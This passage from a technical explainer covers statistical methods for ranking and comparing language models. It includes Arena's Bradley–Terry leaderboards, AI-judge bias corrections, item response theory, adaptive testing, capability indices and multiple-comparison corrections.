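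In July 2025, Arena also began giving less weight to frequent match-ups, so that newer models with few votes count fairly. This widened the intervals and produced more ties.

Style control adjusts for the way an answer looks. Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers whatever their content, so the analyst adds the differences in style to the regression:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + β · (zᵢ − zⱼ)),

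where zᵢ describes features of model i's answer, such as its length, and β measures their average effect on voters. Suppose that A wins 60% of votes against B, that its answers are always one unit longer, and that votes across the leaderboard put the effect of one unit at 0.2. A's adjusted lead is then 0.405 − 0.2 = 0.205, or 36 points instead of 70.

Adjusting for style can remove part of a model's real advantage, as when A writes longer answers because it explains more and users value the explanations. The effects of style also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena noticed that they were different for search and returned its search leaderboard to the unadjusted Bradley–Terry model while it studied them.

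LMArena has publicly released its code as Arena-Rank, a Python package that fits the basic model and the style-controlled version, reweights the match-ups and calculates the intervals by formula. It runs more than 30 times faster than the old code. Anyone can use it to recompute a leaderboard from the votes Arena has published.

The largest change to the preference data in 2026 was a new source of votes. Since March, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and since May these votes have counted towards the leaderboards. Arena found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. It added a term for each bias to the regression, which removes the average effect but assumes that each bias is equally strong for every pair of models.

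The new votes also come from longer, harder conversations with more coding. An unchanged model's score can therefore shift because the mix of prompts has changed.

In June 2026, Arena also opened a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses signals such as retries and user corrections as well as preferences. Arena redefined two of these signals in the autumn, and many models' scores shifted after the second change.

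### Strength that depends on the prompt

A single strength is a good summary only if a model's advantage is similar across prompts. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this by letting strength vary with the prompt:

θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + x · βᵢ,

where x describes the prompt. They fitted this version to a set of about 140,000 Arena votes, using ten models and ten tags, such as code, creativity and mathematics. They then estimated the gap between every two models for a given kind of prompt and calculated each model's range of possible ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is ten minus the number significantly worse.

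Rankings differed greatly between types of prompts. xAI's Grok-4 ranked first of ten models for creative prompts and last for complex coding, and its 95% range covered a single rank in each case. Alibaba's Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding (95% range 1–3) and ninth for creative prompts (4–10). An overall ranking would mislead a buyer who needs only one kind of work. However, most of the ranges for individual prompt tags were wide. For problem solving, eight of the ten models could have ranked first.

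Some of the precise results depend on the form of the equation, which adds up the effects of separate tags. The estimate for a complex coding prompt is therefore the sum of six effects, with no interaction between them. On prompts tagged only as code, Grok-4 ranked fifth (3–8). The study also treated the turns of a conversation as independent, which may make the ranges too narrow. Each range applies to only one model on one kind of prompt, so about five of the 100 single-tag ranges can be expected to miss the true rank.

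Avelar Menendez and colleagues also ranked five older models by prompt length. For prompts of fewer than 240 tokens, a version of GPT-4 was clearly first. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have had any rank from one to five. The analysis extends a straight line for each model, and the uncertainty in its slope matters more as the prompt gets longer, so the overlapping ranks don't show that the models are equally good at long prompts.

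### Cycles and uneven match-ups

The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It determines how often A beats C from the win rates for the other two pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. The 129 models in Ameli and colleagues' data form 8,256 pairs. Each pair could have its own win rate, but Bradley–Terry describes all the win rates with 128 free parameters.

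When the assumption fails, the ratings depend on how often each pair of models is compared. Suppose the first two results each come from 100 votes, but A and C split another 100 votes evenly. The best-fitting strengths put A 23 points above B, although their direct votes imply 70. If A and C had split 1,000 votes evenly instead, A's lead over B would shrink to 3 points, even with the same votes between A and B. If the assumption held, uneven match-ups would affect only the precision of the ratings. Reweighting the match-ups, as Arena does, stops the most frequent pairs from dominating the ratings, but one number per model still can't describe results that violate the assumption.

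An apparent cycle may also be noise. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of software for running coding agents. Claude Code beat Codex CLI by 46 points to 44, Codex CLI beat mini-swe-agent by 46 to 44, and mini-swe-agent beat Claude Code by 49 to 41. The intervals for all three margins included zero, so the results are compatible with a cycle, a consistent order or no difference.

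### What counts as one game

SWE-Duel uses tests instead of voters to compare coding agents. One agent adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without being told about the bug, and wins the turn if its revised version passes all the tests, including hidden ones for the bug. The agents then swap roles. The main tournament had 11 agents, 50 matches and 1,500 turns. Minn and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the match results, counting draws as half-wins, and bootstrapped the matches.

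GPT-5.5 running in Codex CLI came first with a strength of +2.82, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent with +2.46. The difference implies a 59% chance that GPT-5.5 would win a match between them. But GPT-5.5's interval ran from +1.30 to +9.48, and its rank could have been anywhere from first to fifth. No two neighbouring agents in the table were distinguishable at the 95% level. The ratings are based on only 50 results, even though there were 1,500 turns.

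Minn and colleagues then refitted the model with each turn as a separate game. The leader fell to fourth and Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent rose to first, though the intervals of the top seven all overlapped. The match-level ranking is based only on who won more turns in each match, so winning by one turn counts the same as winning by ten, whereas the turn-level ranking rewards large margins.

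Scoring rules mattered even more. In 281 turns, an agent failed to produce a valid task, which gave its opponent an automatic win. Without those turns, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth in the match ranking to third. But nine of its ten wins as a bug-hider came from a single task that it had reused against every opponent. Minn and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks instead of turns for the turn-level intervals, and Nemotron's range without the automatic wins was 1–10. The match bootstrap doesn't account for reused tasks, so its intervals may be too narrow.

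Tests avoid the subjectivity of votes but can still give wrong results. Minn and colleagues judged three of the rejected repairs valid in a sample of 50 turns that the reviewing agent lost only on the hidden tests.

### Dropping a handful of votes

A few unusual votes may also decide the top of a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every subset is impossible, so they gave each vote a weight of one and approximated its influence by calculating how a small reduction in that weight would change the gap between two models. They then removed the votes whose removal was predicted to narrow the gap most, refitted the Bradley–Terry model and checked whether the order had changed. The refit confirms every reported reversal, although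 the method may have missed a smaller set.

Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in a historical Arena dataset moved the top rank from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a loss lowers a model's estimated rating in proportion to the win probability that the Bradley–Terry model had predicted for it. A loss with a predicted 90% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

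| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
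| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Rankings based on bootstrap intervals were also fragile. In some arenas, the top model was no longer the sole leader after Huang and colleagues removed a small fraction of the votes.

These figures don't measure sampling error, because the procedure removes only votes that hurt one model, whereas random sampling removes favourable and unfavourable votes alike. The procedure will also easily reverse any near-tie, as it should. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes with an average p(1 − p) of 0.2. The standard error of its score is about 5.5 points, and removing two upset losses raises the score by only about 0.3. The top two GPT-4 versions must have been almost exactly level, and an ordinary confidence interval for the gap between them would have shown no clear leader.

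The percentages are also hard to compare across datasets. In a direct contest with n votes, a model whose lead is just significant has about 1.96√n more wins than losses, and removing that many of its wins erases the lead. That number is about 20% of the votes when n is 100 and 0.2% when n is a million. A sound lead in a large dataset can therefore depend on a tiny share of the votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. This may be right, and MT-bench is still the most robust if the number of removed votes is divided by √n. But MT-bench compared only six models, and its leader may simply have been further ahead. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of models with closer scores were easier to reverse.

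The check is more useful for finding suspicious data. It identifies votes to inspect, and an AI model used to review the two influential Arena votes labeled both atypical. The check also shows how little manipulation could change a close ranking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred false votes to 1.7 million changed the top of Arena's ranking. Standard errors don't account for such manipulation, or for developers privately testing many variants and publishing the best.

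### Preferences from AI judges

Human votes are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask an AI model to choose between answers. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and AI judges in how easily removing votes changed the rankings. But an AI judge can produce stable rankings and still prefer different answers than people do.

AI judges are known to sometimes favour an answer because of its position, its length or its similarity to their own writing. Position bias is the easiest to handle. Randomising the order of the answers keeps the bias from favouring either model, but it shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose that a judge always picks the first answer in 20% of cases and otherwise agrees with humans, who prefer A 60% of the time. A's win rate falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, and its lead falls from 70 Elo points to 56. Judging every pair in both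 orders reveals inconsistent verdicts, which the analyst can count as ties.

Showing the answers in random order doesn't remove an AI judge's bias towards longer answers or towards models from its own family. If A always writes longer answers, or belongs to the same family as the judge, the bias favours A in every comparison. Collecting more AI verdicts then narrows the interval around the wrong value.

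A small sample of human votes can correct this. The method is called prediction-powered inference, because the judge's verdicts serve as predictions of what humans would say. The judge evaluates a large set of N comparisons, and both the judge and humans evaluate a smaller random sample of n from the same source. The estimated human preference for A is

judge's average on the large set + (human average − judge's average) on the small set.

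The term in brackets estimates the judge's bias. The standard error includes the uncertainty of both parts:

SE = √(Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n).

Suppose the judge prefers A in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. In a separate sample of 400, humans prefer A 55% of the time and the judge prefers A 61% of the time. The corrected estimate is 62 + (55 − 61) = 56%. If the judge and the humans disagree on 20% of the sample, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 51.6% to 60.4%. On the rating scale, A's lead is 42 points, with an interval from about 11 to 74. The judge's verdicts alone would have given a lead of 85 rating points and a win-rate interval of 61% to 63%, which excludes the corrected estimate.

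The correction removes the bias, but the gain in precision can be small. The 400 human votes alone would give 55% ± 4.9 points, and adding 10,000 AI verdicts reduces the margin only to ± 4.4, about as much as 80 extra human votes would. If the disagreement rate were 10%, the margin would be ± 3.2 points, equivalent to adding more than 500 human votes. With a disagreement rate much above 25%, the basic formula would give a wider margin than the human votes alone. Refined versions avoid this by giving the AI judge's verdicts less weight when they predict human votes poorly.

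An older correction uses the judge's error rates directly. In the same sample, the judge chose A in 87% of the cases where humans preferred A and in 29% of those where they preferred B. If humans prefer A at a true rate p, the judge should choose A at a rate of 0.87p + 0.29(1 − p). Setting this equal to the judge's overall rate of 62% gives p ≈ 57%, close to the other estimate. The interval for p must account for uncertainty in both error rates and in the 62%.

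Both corrections require a sample of human votes that represents the comparisons in question. A judge's bias towards long answers may be strong for essays and weak for code, and it may change when a new model with a different style joins the leaderboard. A correction estimated on last year's models can therefore be wrong for this year's. To rank many models, analysts need human votes that cover all of them. They can then apply the same method to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, correcting its slope instead of a simple average.

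## Estimating ability when questions differ with item response theory

A Bradley–Terry contest can be between an AI model and a test question, with a right answer counting as a win for the model and a wrong answer as a win for the question. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, builds on this idea. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question on one scale, so analysts can compare models that answered different questions. It also shows which questions help to tell models apart.

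### One, two and three parameters

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The Rasch model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with an item's difficulty b in place of the opponent's strength. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving an item of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0. AI models never face each other, but the items they share make their abilities comparable, just as shared opponents do in Bradley–Terry.

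Suppose that, based on earlier results, every item on one benchmark has an estimated difficulty of −1 and every item on another has an estimated difficulty of +1. Model A solves 80 of 100 items on the first, and model B solves 60 of 100 on the second. A's estimated ability is −1 + ln(80/20) = 0.39, and B's is higher, at 1 + ln(60/40) = 1.41, despite its lower score.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

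P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If one model's ability is half a unit above an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, they solve the item 62% and 38% of the time when its discrimination, a, is 1. When a is 3, the rates are 82% and 18%, so the item separates the models much better.

Weak models can still guess on multiple-choice tests. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor c:

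P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

For an item with four options, c is about 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Some analysts add a ceiling d below 1 for items that even the strongest models tend to miss.

### Fitting the parameters

The data are a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. The analyst looks for the abilities and item parameters that make the whole table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a typical procedure:

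1. Start from rough values based on the observed scores.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the best-fitting ability for each model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best-fitting parameters for each item.
4. Rescale the results, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until they stop changing.

The rescaling is necessary because the answers don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as in the Bradley–Terry model. So does doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations. Analysts often rescale the abilities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.5 then means that a model is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the models in the table.

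The procedure may also stop at a solution that is not the best one, because abilities and discriminations multiply each other. The best-fitting difficulty is infinite for items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, so analysts either drop them or use priors to keep the estimates finite.

Standard software can fail on large tables of answers. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 2,211 models on six benchmarks. The widely used R package mirt failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks. Their method, which breaks the problem into a series of simpler matrix calculations, was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative.

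### The error of an ability estimate

Suppose that the item parameters are known. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is

Σ a(u − P),

and its curvature is −Σ a²P(1 − P). A sharply curved peak means that only a narrow range of abilities fits the answers well. The curvature without its minus sign is the Fisher information, and the standard error is one over its square root:

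I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P), SE(θ) ≈ 1/√I(θ).

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 items with a = 1, the information is 500 × 0.25 = 125 and the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.09. If it has a 95% chance, the information is 500 × 0.0475 = 23.75 and the standard error is 0.21.

| Share of items solved | Standard error of ability, 500 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.09 |
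|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 500 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 780 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1,390 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 2,630 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 12,600 |

Nearly solved benchmarks stop separating models because the effect of ability on the score shrinks faster than the score's standard error. With 500 items, the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% to 1.0 at 95%. A lead of 0.3 in ability is worth 7.4 points when the weaker model scores 50%, but only 1.2 points when it scores 95%. The z-score for this lead therefore drops from about 2.4 to 1.0.

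Guessing also reduces the information an item provides about a model's ability. For an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty equal to the model's ability, a 25% chance of guessing correctly lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15.

A higher discrimination, a, increases an item's total information and concentrates it near the item's difficulty. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that the total information of a two-parameter item over the whole ability scale equals a, while the peak is a²/4. Doubling a from 1 to 2 quadruples the peak, but makes the item less informative for models whose ability is more than about 1.7 units from its difficulty. Benchmark designers face a similar choice when they set difficulties. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 items of equal difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely, while 1,000 of varied difficulty cover a wide range with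 more noise.

Other data on a model's behaviour can reduce the error further. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use the length of each model's written reasoning to estimate its ability. Among the more than 80 open models they tested on mathematics, the more able ones tended to write longer reasoning, and using this correlation narrowed the confidence intervals. However, if two models give identical answers, the one with shorter reasoning will tend to get the lower ability estimate, which would be unfair to a model trained to be concise.

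### Choosing items for each model

An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability, so giving every model the same items is wasteful. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised exams. They first estimated item parameters from the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program gives it one item, estimates its ability, then chooses the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability, repeating until it has given a set number of items.

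The method was tested on saved checkpoints from the training of six models. The table compares it with two simpler methods that choose items at random, using two measures for which lower is better. Rank distance measures how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another test of the same capability. Variation measures how much the training curve jumps up and down relative to its overall rise.

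| Method | Rank distance: 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Variation: 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Ability, random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Scoring models by estimated ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing items adaptively produced most of the reduction in variation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the adaptive method beat random sampling on both measures using one fiftieth as many items. The benefit for rank distance almost disappeared at 500 items, so adaptive testing is most useful when each answer is expensive.

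The method can also stop as soon as the standard error is small enough. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method avoids low-discrimination items, many of which have wrong answer keys. In a test of 100 MMLU questions, random sampling included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and the adaptive method included 0.01.

These results come from models in training, most with about seven billion parameters, so they don't show that the method would separate two finished frontier models. A new model that is better than all 102 calibration models would quickly be given the items that none of them solved. The fit assigns these items the same maximum difficulty, so it can't rank them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting with newer models.

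Adaptive testing also prevents a paired comparison when two models answer different items. The estimated difference in their ability then depends on accurate estimates of the item parameters.

### Probabilities that one model is abler

Most applications of IRT to language models report abilities without intervals. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added intervals to an existing neural network that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling. It used the Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty around a fitted value as a bell curve whose width depends on the curvature of the likelihood. The data covered 12 models, several from 2023, and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The probability that one model was more able than the other exceeded 95% in only 2 of the 66 pairs.

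This result is hard to reconcile with the amount of data. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a gap on 29,309 items is at most 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of 0.6 points would be significant in an ordinary comparison of scores. The fitted abilities also spread over about 14 units, so the intervals must be very wide for almost every pair to remain in doubt. Mandujano Reyes checked the method by predicting held-out answers and found the predicted probabilities reasonably accurate, but this check doesn't show whether the ability intervals have the right width. They are probably too wide, and they don't show that 64 pairs of models are practically equal. Wide intervals would be appropriate for a claim about new benchmarks, since the data include only 11, but the method doesn't model variation between benchmarks.

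The study's figures on item information are more useful. According to the fitted parameters, 44% of the items had almost no Fisher information at the ability of the median model, and 88% had almost none at the ability of the strongest model.

Mandujano Reyes also tested whether a small set of informative items could reproduce the ranking from all the items. The 200 most informative items gave a rank correlation of 0.64 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. Averaging the information over the uncertainty in difficulty raised this to 0.87, but 200 random items gave 0.96. Mandujano Reyes attributes the random items' strong result to the fact that the full ranking came from the same fitted parameters. Another likely reason is that all 12 models received the same subset, and items that are informative at one ability can be useless at another, a problem that adaptive testing avoids.

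### Finding faulty items

IRT can also reveal errors in an answer key. When the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models generally did better. They then fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1, so that very able models almost always match the key, and once with a ceiling of 0, so that they almost never do, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better.

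Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In one flagged item about Japanese business etiquette, the answer labelled as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were copied from older benchmarks.

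These precision figures need some caution because Land and Bikel used AI models to decide which keys were wrong. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key, and other strong models then judged whether the key was wrong, so the judges are likely to agree with the method. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, came close, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

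Faulty answer keys can favour particular models. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the faulty labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, reproducing these errors would raise the model's ordinary accuracy score.

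### Sharing information between groups of items

Benchmarks often divide their items into categories, some of which are small. Estimating each category separately is noisy, while combining them all hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which a hierarchical model treats the category rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

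Suppose that a model averages 70% across many categories, that its true rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that it solves 18 of 20 items in one category. If the true rate there were 70%, the sampling error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 points. The weight on the category's own score is

w = 10²/(10² + 10.2²) ≈ 0.49,

so the estimate is 0.49 × 90% + 0.51 × 70%, or about 80%. The uncertainty falls from 10 points to 7. With 180 successes on 200 items, w would be 0.90 and the estimate 88%.

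Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, apply this approach to repeated answers within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. A basic version is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = overall level + model effect + domain effect + item effect.

The effects at each level share a distribution, so results from one reasoning test inform the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when one agent task costs hundreds of dollars. The priors also have the most influence when samples are small.

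Bayesian estimates are also useful near a threshold. Suppose developers decide to worry about a capability once a model's true success rate exceeds 25%. With a uniform prior, 24 successes in 100 attempts give a 44% probability that the rate is above the threshold, and 26 successes give 62%. A strict cut-off at 25 successes would classify these two results differently, even though they are similar.

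Luettgau and colleagues also suggest concluding that two estimates differ when their intervals don't overlap and that they are equivalent when the intervals overlap fully. The first rule misses real differences, as it does with ordinary confidence intervals, and the second can mistake imprecise estimates for equal ones. It is better to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference.

NIST recommends a similar tool, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this is a Rasch model in which the item difficulties come from a bell curve. The analyst averages the chance of a correct answer over that curve to estimate accuracy on all similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates close to the ordinary averages but with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on the model's assumptions being right, including the shape of the difficulty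 distribution.

The mixed model can also separate data noise from prediction noise. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and one on logical arguments. They answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their success rates varied more between questions. To measure performance more precisely, an evaluator would gain more from repeated answers on the logic task and from new questions on the table task.

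### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They model the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. They fitted this curve by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had no score on most benchmarks, but those with scores on several benchmarks linked the rest. METR's time horizon is a related measure, which uses the time a task takes people in place of an estimated difficulty.

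The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and scores near 50%, a gap of 0.2 units is about 5 percentage points. The paper's error bars don't show whether such gaps are statistically significant. Ho and colleagues drew each bar to the point where moving that model's capability away from its best estimate made the fit 5% worse. The bars show how sensitive the fit is to each estimate, but they have no stated probability of containing the true capability.

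The index now covers 41 benchmarks and combines IRT with Bayesian modelling, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for domains such as mathematics. To compute their intervals, it takes about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit and re-estimates each model's capability in 10,000 bootstrap refits, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, so it is a 90% interval, about 16% narrower than a 95% interval would be.

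Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for the general index. For a domain index, at least two scores must lie between 5% and 95%, because scores outside that range give little information about capability. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit this bias, but the intervals can't correct for developers who tune their models to particular benchmarks.

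Using whole benchmarks instead of items also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They used benchmark averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each item.

### When the assumptions fail

Most applications assume that one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. How such models rank against each other therefore depends on how many coding and image benchmarks the index includes. Hofmann and colleagues got better results when they estimated a separate ability for each of their six benchmarks than when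 they estimated one ability for all six.

The assumption of a single ability fails more clearly when the test-takers include people. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities, which together predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does. But only 6% of the possible scores are available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The final version assumes, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even so, six of ten runs placed the best AI models above the average person on abstract reasoning, and the other four placed them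 below.

The formulas also assume that items are independent, meaning that they have nothing in common beyond the ability they measure. Questions about the same passage violate this assumption, so the design effect applies to abilities as well as scores. If the 500 half-solved items came in passages of five, and the errors left after accounting for ability had a correlation of 0.3 within each passage, the true standard error would be 0.13 instead of 0.09. Analysts can detect this dependence with Yen's Q3 statistic. They subtract the predicted probability from each answer's score, then check whether the resulting errors for two items are correlated across models. *CalibratedRubric* recommends this check but does not carry it out. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead account for the dependence with a hierarchical model that groups prompts with similar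 meanings. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error of their estimates by 4% to 73%.

Item parameters such as difficulty should be the same for every group of models. According to the manual for the statistical software Stata, this property, called invariance, holds when the IRT model fits the population exactly. Leaked questions violate invariance because they become easier only for the models that trained on them. If leaks lower the difficulty of every item by 0.5 for one model, its estimated ability rises by 0.5. Differences in test procedures can have a similar effect. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards and found systematic shifts in ability between the two leaderboards' procedures.

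Estimating item parameters precisely requires many test-takers. Human exams can use thousands, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models and Mandujano Reyes had 12. For a Rasch item that half of N test-takers solve, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√N, which is 0.04 with 2,000 test-takers, 0.20 with 100 and 0.58 with 12. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test-taker.

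Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Other studies often include several versions of the same model.

Errors in the estimated item difficulties partly cancel out over a long test. Errors in the estimated discriminations are more harmful in adaptive testing, because the program selects items with high estimates. Some of these estimates are high by chance, so the test provides less information than calculated and the reported standard error is too small.

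### When an average score is enough

If all the models answer the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in exactly the same order as their average scores. In the two-parameter model, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

Σ a·u = Σ a·P.

The answers affect only the left-hand side, which is a score that adds up the values of *a* for the items answered correctly. Suppose that a test has five items with *a* = 1.5 and five with *a* = 0.5. Model A solves four of the first group and two of the second, while model B solves two of the first and all five of the second. B has the higher accuracy, with seven right answers to six, but A has the higher weighted score, 7 to 5.5, and therefore the higher estimated ability.

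*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between accuracy and ability on two benchmarks, but 23% to 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Models can easily move that far when tiny differences separate many of them, and these moves don't show that the new order is more accurate.

According to the study, the changes occur because ability estimates give more credit for difficult items. But when all AI models answer the same items, the two-parameter model gives harder items no extra weight. With a guessing parameter, a right answer to a very hard item counts for less, because the AI model may have guessed. The study also presents the wider spread of abilities among top models as an advantage over accuracy. The ability scale stretches out scores near 100%, but it stretches their errors too. Separating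 the top models requires harder items on either scale.

Average scores are also better when the items represent the work a user needs done. A company that needs all of its customers' questions answered has no reason to give more weight to the questions that best separate AI models. When two models have complete results on the same items, a paired test estimates the uncertainty in their score difference without assuming a single underlying ability or a particular response curve. IRT is most useful when models have answered different items, when each answer is expensive, or when the benchmark needs checking.

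## Comparing many models at once with corrections and rank intervals

A paired test at the 5% level limits false positives for one pair of models, but a leaderboard invites many comparisons. Nine models form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs. If all nine are equally good and an analyst tests every pair, an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 pairs will appear to differ significantly. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

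1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%.

This chance is the family-wise error rate, and the set of tests it covers is the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Limiting it to 5% is less strict than limiting the family-wise error rate to 5%, because it allows a few errors in a long list of correct findings.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a developer compares a new model with six rivals and gets p-values of 0.003, 0.009, 0.027, 0.031, 0.045 and 0.40. Five of the six are below 0.05.

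The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only the first result remains significant at that level. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the chances for the six tests, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%.

Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each rejected null hypothesis, from 0.05/6 to 0.05/5, 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which here leaves two significant results. Relaxing the threshold is safe because a rejected null hypothesis was either false, in which case the correction no longer has to account for it, or true, in which case the family of tests already contains an error.

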